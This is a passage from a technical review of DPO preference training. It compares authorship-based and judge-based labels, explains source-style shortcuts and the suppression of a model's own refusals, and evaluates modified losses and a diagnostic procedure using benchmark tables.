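The three worst recipes all train the model to lower the probability of its own text. When rejected samples come from the current model, their effects cancel out on average at the first training step. But these samples were fixed and training ran for three epochs, so the cancellation would have weakened as the model changed. Lowering the probability of the stored refusals could then make the model less likely to refuse, whether or not it learned to recognise GPT-4o's style.

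The safest recipe also rejects the model's own text, so suppressing a model's own outputs can't always be harmful. The harm probably depends on whether the suppressed text is a refusal. One could test this by dropping every pair in which the model's rejected answer was a refusal, and using a comparison group with the same number of pairs.

Exchanging data between models would separate the two explanations more cleanly. Wang and colleagues already have six models and a set of GPT-4o pairs for each:

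| Training data | Is the rejected text the trained model's own? | Does authorship predict the label? |
|---|---|---|
| Llama trained on GPT-4o over Llama | Yes | Yes |
| Mistral trained on GPT-4o over Llama | No | Yes |
| Llama trained on the same answers, with a judge's labels | In some pairs | Less well |

If Mistral became as unsafe on Llama's pairs as on its own, that would strongly support the shortcut explanation, because the rejected texts would not include Mistral's own refusals. Suppression would be the better explanation if only models trained on their own rejected answers became unsafe. Llama's and Mistral's refusals may share some wording, so the researchers should also track the log-probability of refusals that each model wrote before training. In the third case, they would need to check how often the judge reverses the original label, because the model could still learn the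 shortcut if the judge nearly always favoured GPT-4o.

### A score for useful and incidental differences

Huang and Goyal made a similar comparison for general chat. They trained models on their pairs of Gemma-2-9B-IT and Mistral-7B-Instruct responses to 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts, once with the reward model's labels and once with the Gemma response always chosen. When they trained Gemma-2B-IT, the responses came from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral instead. The trained models had written neither response in a pair, so suppression of a model's own outputs cannot explain any difference between the two labelings.

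| Model trained | Labels | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | Before DPO | 12.6 | 5.41 | 8.9 |
| | Reward model | 14.1 | 5.52 | 10.6 |
| | Fixed by author | 13.3 | 5.24 | 6.7 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct | Before DPO | 14.2 | 4.66 | 10.9 |
| | Reward model | 20.0 | 5.01 | 13.6 |
| | Fixed by author | 17.8 | 4.54 | 14.9 |
| Gemma-2B-IT | Before DPO | 16.1 | 4.80 | 5.4 |
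| | Reward model | 22.4 | 4.96 | 7.7 |
| | Fixed by author | 16.8 | 4.53 | 6.2 |

Arena-Hard reports win rates, as AlpacaEval does, and MT-Bench scores conversations out of 10. Fixed labels gave worse results in eight of nine comparisons. Huang and Goyal describe the models trained on fixed labels as worse than before DPO, which is true on MT-Bench but not on length-controlled AlpacaEval. (Their main table gives 10.3 for LLaMA-3.2's AlpacaEval score with fixed labels, apparently copied from the row for a different pair of generators. The table above uses the figure from their complete results.)

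Training with fixed labels also lowered LLaMA-2's scores on tests unlike the training data. Its school mathematics score fell from 23.3 to 18.6, but only to 22.2 with the reward model's labels. Its score on MixEval-Hard, a mixture of difficult benchmark questions, fell from 24.6 to 20.6 with fixed labels but rose to 25.7 with the reward model's labels.

To predict such differences before training, they propose the distance-calibrated reward margin (DCRM), which divides the useful difference between two responses by the total difference:

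$$\text{DCRM}(y_c,y_r)=\frac{\sigma(r_\Delta)-0.5}{e_\Delta+p_\Delta+1}$$

Here $r_\Delta$ is the reward model's reward for the chosen response minus its reward for the rejected one. The edit distance $e_\Delta$ counts the tokens one must insert, delete or replace to turn one response into the other, and $p_\Delta$ is the absolute difference between their log-probabilities under the reference model. For small reward differences, the numerator is about $r_\Delta/4$, so doubling the reward difference roughly doubles the score. The score is negative if the reward model gives the rejected response a higher reward than the chosen one.

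For LLaMA-2, the average DCRM put the datasets in exactly the same order as AlpacaEval did. The DCRM values are in units of $10^{-5}$.

| Pairs | Edit distance | Reward difference | DCRM | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own, best over worst of five | 427 | 0.028 | 4.54 | 22.4 |
| Gemma, best over worst of five | 370 | 0.017 | 2.87 | 15.9 |
| Mistral, best over worst of five | 526 | 0.021 | 1.59 | 15.5 |
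| Gemma and Mistral, labelled by reward model | 542 | 0.020 | 1.13 | 14.1 |
| Gemma over Mistral | 542 | 0.010 | 0.43 | 13.3 |

Across a larger group of datasets, DCRM's correlation with the gain was 0.59 on AlpacaEval, 0.49 on Arena-Hard and only 0.20 on MT-Bench. The log-probability difference alone had a correlation of −0.55 with the AlpacaEval gain, so the full formula predicted that gain only slightly better than one of its parts.

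The same-source pairs also had an advantage in selection because the reward model picked them from five samples, while the mixed pairs had only one response from each generator. When the researchers used the reward model to pick the mixed pair with the largest reward difference from five responses per generator, LLaMA-2 scored 16.2, about the same as with pairs from Gemma alone or Mistral alone. For the other two models, the mixed pairs scored between the two generators' own pairs. Mixing sources therefore seems to do little harm if a judge labels the pairs. The model's own pairs still did better for LLaMA-2 and Gemma-2B, but for LLaMA-3.2, pairs from Llama-3-8B-Instruct did best (27.8 against 22.8).

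Selecting the pair with the highest DCRM instead of the largest reward difference raised the results on mixed pairs by a further 0.6 to 2.8 points. Choosing pairs by similarity alone worked poorly. LLaMA-2 scored 22.4 when trained on its own pairs selected by DCRM, but only 14.8 when the researchers ignored the reward difference and picked the most similar pairs.

### Where the two studies agree

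Both studies find that labels based on authorship work worse than a judge's labels, and that models do well when trained on pairs they wrote themselves. Huang and Goyal also show directly what a model can pick up from the source. After LLaMA-2 learned to prefer Gemma's responses to Mistral's, five of the ten tokens that had become most common in its answers were parts of emoji. The others were mostly formatting symbols such as asterisks, which Gemma used more than Mistral.

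They also paired human answers to school mathematics problems with LLaMA-2's own rejected answers, the same arrangement of sources as in SPIN. Accuracy fell from 23.9% to 18.2%, and the model began to repeat meaningless calculations full of digits. Digits were more common in the chosen answers than in the rejected ones, so the bag-of-words mechanism predicts this kind of degenerate text. Suppression may have contributed too, since the rejected answers were the model's own.

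The studies differ on why labelling by author does harm. DCRM is an average over pairs, so it doesn't measure whether a difference points the same way throughout the dataset. Suppose every pair contains one response with emoji and one without. If the response with emoji is chosen half the time, the model has no reason to learn to use them, but if it is always chosen, the model can take a shortcut and identify the chosen response by its emoji alone. DCRM could be the same in both cases. When the Gemma and Mistral pairs were labelled by author, the distances stayed the same, and DCRM fell only because about 30% of the labels now contradicted the reward model.

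As a result, some bad datasets can still score well. Pairs that always preferred Gemma's response to Llama-3-8B-Instruct's had an average DCRM of 2.27 for LLaMA-3.2, twice that of the judged Gemma and Mistral pairs. Training on them lowered the AlpacaEval score from 14.2 to 10.3, while training on the judged pairs raised it to 20.0. The reward difference and edit distance can't explain this failure, but a consistent difference in style could.

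A judge's labels do not always help. Geng and colleagues relabelled their Qwen pairs with GPT-4o and saw no improvement. Their generators came from one model family and the judge reversed only a fifth of the labels, so there may have been fewer misleading differences in style to remove and fewer mistakes to correct. Huang and Goyal used generators from different families, and their results support the shortcut explanation for chat quality, although reversing the labels also changed how many were correct. They did not test harmful requests, so we can't tell from their experiments how much of the safety loss in Wang and colleagues' models had the same cause.

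## Changes to the loss and the data that limit the damage

Suppression and source shortcuts need different remedies. A developer can limit suppression by changing the loss so that it lowers the probability of the rejected response less or raises the probability of the chosen response more. A source shortcut comes from the data, so it remains under any loss that rewards the model for telling chosen responses from rejected ones.

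### Five modified losses

Write $\Delta_c$ and $\Delta_r$ for how far the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses have moved from their values under the reference model. DPO minimises $-\log\sigma(\beta M)$, where $M$ is the margin $\Delta_c-\Delta_r$. One remedy keeps this loss and adds an SFT term, $-\alpha\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)$. The other four change $M$:

| Loss | $M$ | Setting |
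|---|---|---|
| DPO | $\Delta_c-\Delta_r$ | |
| DPO-Positive | $\Delta_c-\Delta_r-\lambda\max(0,-\Delta_c)$ | $\lambda=5$ |
| DPO-Shift | $\Delta_c-f\,\Delta_r$ | $f$ from 0.5 to just below 1 |
| Bounded DPO | $\Delta_c-\log(\mu e^{\Delta_r}+1-\mu)$ | $\mu=0.5$ |
| Gradient-Gated DPO | $\Delta_c-G\,\Delta_r$ | $G$ differs for each pair |

DPO-Positive adds a penalty when the chosen response becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. *DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the rejected response's term by a factor $f$ below 1, so the two outcomes in the first section's example no longer have the same loss. At $f=0.9$, $M$ is 9.5 if the chosen response gains 5 points and the rejected one loses 5, but 8 if the chosen response loses 10 and the rejected one loses 20.

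The bounded loss of Cho and colleagues replaces the policy's probability of the rejected response with a mixture of the policy's and the reference model's probabilities. At $\mu=0.5$, the mixture cannot fall below half the reference probability, so lowering the rejected response's probability further soon does little to reduce the loss.

Mouiche and Bahi instead scale the rejected term according to the rejected response's current likelihood. Their gate is $G=\sigma(50\,(s-0.10))$, where $s$ is the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities. It is close to 1 for likely text and falls to 0.007 for text with near-zero probability. A second version uses only the least likely tenth of the tokens, but with its default settings it never reduces the rejected term below 44% of its normal size.

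Two other proposals are closely related. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MaPPO*, replace $f$ with the gap between two reward scores, so pairs of nearly equal quality create almost no downward push. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) adds a term meant to conserve the total probability of the two responses, so that less of it can shift to other text.

### The push on one pair

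Suppose the chosen response has fallen from −120 to −130 and the rejected one from −80 to −100, with $\beta=0.1$. Suppose also that the rejected response has 40 tokens. Differentiating each loss gives the upward push on the chosen log-probability and the downward push on the rejected one:

| Loss | Push on chosen | Push on rejected | Rejected as share of chosen | Same share at the first step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
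| DPO | 0.027 | 0.027 | 100% | 100% |
| With SFT term, $\alpha=1$ | 1.027 | 0.027 | 3% | 5% |
| DPO-Positive | 0.589 | 0.098 | 17% | 100% |
| DPO-Shift, $f=0.9$ | 0.031 | 0.028 | 90% | 90% |
| Bounded DPO | 0.072 | below 0.000001 | 0% | 50% |
| Gradient-Gated DPO | 0.060 | 0.017 | 29% | 85% |

The share matters because the two responses depend on the same parameters. In the earlier two-parameter example of displacement, the inner product of the chosen and rejected gradients was twice the squared length of the chosen gradient. In that case, the chosen response gains probability only if the rejected push is less than half the chosen push. Every remedy except DPO-Shift would meet that condition at this point in training, but only the SFT term would meet it at the first step.

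DPO-Positive more than triples the downward push on the rejected response, because its penalty reduces $M$ and so raises the weight of the whole pair. It protects the chosen response by pushing it up harder, but it does not protect other text that resembles the rejected response.

The bounded loss depends on how far the rejected response's log-probability has fallen, while the gate depends on how unlikely the response has become. If the rejected response in the example had 100 tokens instead of 40, its typical token probability would be 0.37, and the gate would leave DPO unchanged. For a model's own 50-token refusal with a typical token probability of 0.70, the log-probability would have to fall by about 97 points before the gate closed halfway. By then, the model might have stopped refusing. Gating therefore suits rejected responses that were unlikely from the start, and the bounded loss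 looks better suited to the model's own text. This conclusion rests only on the formulas, since the experiments in both papers used public datasets that the models had not written.

### What the modified losses achieved

Cho and colleagues compared four of the losses on Qwen2.5 models. The first three results columns show benchmark scores. The last column shows the KL divergence from the reference model in a deliberately extreme run, with the 0.5B model trained for 100 epochs on 1% of UltraFeedback.

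| Loss | IFEval, 0.5B | IFEval, 7B | GSM8K, 0.5B | KL, extreme run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.25 | 72.73 | 27.45 | 372 |
| With SFT term | 25.95 | 73.53 | 26.91 | 347 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.46 | 72.46 | 29.04 | 240 |
| Bounded DPO | 27.15 | 74.28 | 29.95 | 177 |

The bounded loss performed best on every measure and did not increase training time. But its lead over DPO on instruction following was under 2 points, on a test of 541 prompts, and the researchers ran each setting once.

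The failures are clearer in the extreme run. When asked to solve $X^2+3=12$, the DPO model repeated one equation over and over. The model with the SFT term produced an endless chain of fractions, even though training had made the chosen responses far more likely. DPO-Positive gave a fluent but wrong answer, and the model with the bounded loss gave the correct solutions, 3 and −3, after a muddled derivation. Keeping the chosen responses likely does not prevent degenerate text when training repeats a small dataset this often.

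The SFT term's drawback is that its push stays constant while DPO's shrinks. At $\alpha=1$ it far outweighs DPO's push, so the model mostly imitates the chosen responses. In Cho and colleagues' plots of the loss, setting $\alpha$ to 0.01 or 0.1 left DPO's problem in place, and setting it to 10 favoured policies far from the reference model. Imitation is also harmful when the chosen text is a poor example, so an SFT term would probably worsen the excessive refusals that Li and colleagues got from training on human-written refusals.

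The bounded loss gives a stronger guarantee. With one pair, if every step lowers the loss, the chosen response keeps at least $1-\mu$ of its original probability. At $\mu=0.5$, its log-probability can fall by at most 0.69. With many pairs, the average loss can fall while the loss on one pair rises, so the guarantee no longer covers each pair. The loss also reaches its minimum only when all probability is on the chosen response. Training that far would remove every other good answer, just as unlimited SFT on one response would.

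The first step of DPO-Shift raises the chosen log-probability relative to DPO by an amount proportional to $(1-f)$ times the inner product of the two gradients. Yang, Jiang and colleagues measured that product on UltraFeedback test pairs with a Llama 3-8B model and found it positive in 71.4% of them. The drawback is a smaller margin. At $f=0.95$, the trained model gave the tokens of chosen test responses a typical probability of 0.22, compared with 0.05 after DPO. At $f=1.05$, which rewards the model for lowering the probability of both responses together, the model soon wrote unreadable text.

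The effect on quality was much less consistent. They tested 16 schedules for $f$ on each of two models, and only 10 of the 32 runs beat DPO on MT-Bench. The best fixed value of $f$ for Llama 3-8B was 0.9, which raised the score from 6.51 to 6.74, while no fixed value beat DPO for Qwen 2-7B. They also report favourable win rates, but the judge saw the dataset's reference answer and rewarded closeness to it. This setup favours any method that makes the chosen text more likely.

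Mouiche and Bahi found DPO-Shift much less effective when they trained Pythia-410M on Anthropic-HH. The table shows changes in log-probability:

| Loss | Margin | Chosen responses | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| DPO-Shift | +14.81 | −10.60 | −25.07 |
| IPO | +8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| Gated, typical token | +8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |
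| Gated, least likely tokens | +8.90 | +1.30 | −3.86 |

Running SFT on both responses before DPO did not help here either, since the chosen responses still lost 12.20 points. Gating worked, but it made the margin about 40% smaller and added less than 5% to training time. Cal-DPO did nearly as well without a gate. It adds a term that pulls $\Delta_c$ towards +5 and $\Delta_r$ towards −5 at $\beta=0.1$, which removes the incentive to keep widening the margin.

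Gating raised the chosen log-probability in all eight combinations of four models and two datasets. The last column of the table is harder to interpret because the unrelated text includes answers to other prompts and sentences with shuffled words, and a model loses nothing useful when these become less likely. Judges preferred the gated models in all 32 comparisons, by 52% to 69%, but each comparison used only 30 prompts. Samples from both the DPO and the gated models still often got stuck in repetition.

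Lan and colleagues report the largest gain in quality. Replacing DPO with MaPPO raised Mistral-7B-Instruct's AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 18.2% to 30.6%. In one of their examples, two correct answers to an arithmetic question had reward scores of 0.95 and 0.91. DPO lowered the chosen answer's log-probability from −14.3 to −121.5, while MaPPO raised it to −10.4. The rejected answer's log-probability still fell from −43.4 to −321.1 under MaPPO, even though a factor of 0.04 meant that this pair barely pushed it down. Most of the fall presumably came from training on other pairs, which changing the weight on one pair can't prevent. MaPPO also needs a reward model, and errors in that model affect its training.

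A developer can also remove the pairs that cause displacement. In refusal training, filtering pairs by CHES score worked better than adding an SFT term. However, *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) argues against the general practice of discarding difficult pairs and recommends controlling how the model trains on them instead.

### Why a likely chosen response does not rule out a shortcut

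If GPT-4o wrote every chosen response and the model being trained wrote every rejected one, the model can make the chosen text more likely just by adopting GPT-4o's phrasing and formatting, which is enough to satisfy every remedy above.

A weaker push on rejected responses does change how far the shortcut goes. Suppose a model has one parameter for writing lists and uses them at rate $p$, while chosen responses use them at rate $u_c$ and rejected ones at rate $u_r$. If $a_c$ and $a_r$ are the two pushes, the average push on that parameter is

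$$a_c(u_c-p)-a_r(u_r-p)$$

Under DPO the pushes are equal, so $p$ drops out and leaves $a(u_c-u_r)$. With rates of 0.9 and 0.2, the model keeps adding lists even after it passes 90%. If the rejected push is close to zero, the model stops at 90%, the chosen author's own rate.

Geng and colleagues' headings experiment fits this calculation, since DPO made the model use far more headings than the chosen responses had, whereas SFT brought its use of headings closer to theirs. A modified loss might therefore prevent absurd formatting, but it would not teach the model anything about safety that the labels leave out. None of the four papers that trained with these losses on the benchmarks above reports a test with harmful requests.

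### Changes to the data

Removing the shortcut requires changing who writes the responses or who labels them.

| Change | What it weakens | What remains | Evidence on shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-source pairs with a good labeller | The link between author and label | The labeller's biases, and suppression when the responses are similar | Tested in chat and safety training |
| Several generators writing both chosen and rejected responses | The habits of any one generator | Habits that better models share | Predicted by theory, tested only in part |
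| Matched length and format | The features that were matched | Word choice and other features | Tested in safety training, without clear benefit |
| Refreshed samples | Outdated rejected text | The author cue, if authorship still sets the label | Theory only |

The first change has the best evidence. Huang and Goyal asked GPT-4o-mini to name the three most prominent differences between a model's answers before and after training. When LLaMA-2 trained on its own pairs, 30% of these differences were improvements in a relevant quality such as helpfulness or truthfulness. The share was 29% with Gemma and Mistral pairs labelled by a reward model, but only 19% with the same responses labelled according to which model wrote them. In the training pairs themselves, the shares were much closer, at 40% and 36%. Labelling by source model made the irrelevant differences consistent, which could explain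 why LLaMA-2 learned more of them.

Using several generators removes a shortcut only if the labeller responds to quality alone and the style feature is unrelated to quality, as Curci and colleagues state in their proof. Their experiments with larger pools of generators tested this only partly, because authorship still determined the labels. A developer with two generators and a judge could do better by keeping equal numbers of wins for each generator within every type of prompt. If the judge prefers one generator 70% of the time, this means discarding 40% of the pairs. This design is an inference from the feature-accuracy formula, and testing it directly would take few resources.

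Matching length and format is less promising. Wang and colleagues matched only the average length of the two columns, which can still leave consistent differences within pairs or types of prompt. Stricter matching would fix that, but only if the developer knows which features to match.

Resampling the rejected responses from the current model should help somewhat, even when an external author writes every chosen one. The rate of a stylistic habit in the rejected responses, $u_r$, then follows the model's own rate $p$, so the push on that habit becomes $a_c(u_c-p)$ and stops once the model matches the chosen author. Online MaPPO samples both responses from the latest policy, which also removes the author cue, and uses a reward model to label them. No one appears to have tested whether resampling weakens source shortcuts in practice.

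### A diagnostic procedure

The following checks use measurements from the studies above. Their combined interpretation follows from the mechanisms and has no experimental validation yet.

1. Before training, fit a classifier that sees only style, such as counts of list items, bold phrases, headings and words. Let it compare the two responses to each prompt, as DPO does, and test it on prompts it has not seen. Run it separately on mathematics, code, safety and other types of prompt. Accuracy near 50% makes a simple formatting shortcut unlikely but leaves word choice open. High accuracy means that a shortcut is available, unless style follows from the intended lesson, as it may when refusals are chosen over harmful answers. Repeating the test on pairs of two refusals helps to tell these apart.

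2. During training, log the chosen and rejected log-probabilities separately, for training pairs and held-out pairs. If the chosen responses rise and the rejected ones fall, displacement is not the problem, but a shortcut still may be. If both fall, probability is going elsewhere and the next check matters most. A loss that drops almost to zero very early suggests that the columns are easy to separate, for good or bad reasons.

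3. Before training, save the answer the model gives to each of a few hundred held-out prompts when it always picks the most likely token. Score these saved answers at every checkpoint and generate new ones in the same way. If the saved answers gain probability while most other plausible answers lose it, the squeezing effect is the likely cause. If new answers replace them, read the new ones. Rewordings are harmless, reversals of meaning are not, and repeated words that were common in chosen responses point to the bag-of-words mechanism.

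4. After training, sample several answers to held-out prompts, including harmful requests, harmless requests that resemble them, and ordinary tasks. Compare refusal rates, correctness and variety with those of the starting model. Judge refusals by more than stock phrases.

| Style classifier | Chosen log-probability | Behaviour on held-out prompts | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near chance | Falls | Refusals or correct answers become rarer | Harmful suppression |
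| Near chance | Falls | As good as before or better | Harmless displacement |
| Accurate | Rises | Style changes, but the intended quality does not improve | Source shortcut |
| Accurate | Falls | Worse | Suppression, a shortcut or both |
| Either | Barely changes | Barely changes | Updates too small, or pairs that teach little |

Two more training runs can help explain the ambiguous fourth row. The first keeps the responses but replaces the authorship labels with a judge's labels, and the second keeps the authorship labels but uses the bounded loss. If only the judge's labels restore the lost behaviour, the original labels caused the problem, either by creating a shortcut or because many were wrong. If only the bounded loss restores it, suppression is the better explanation.
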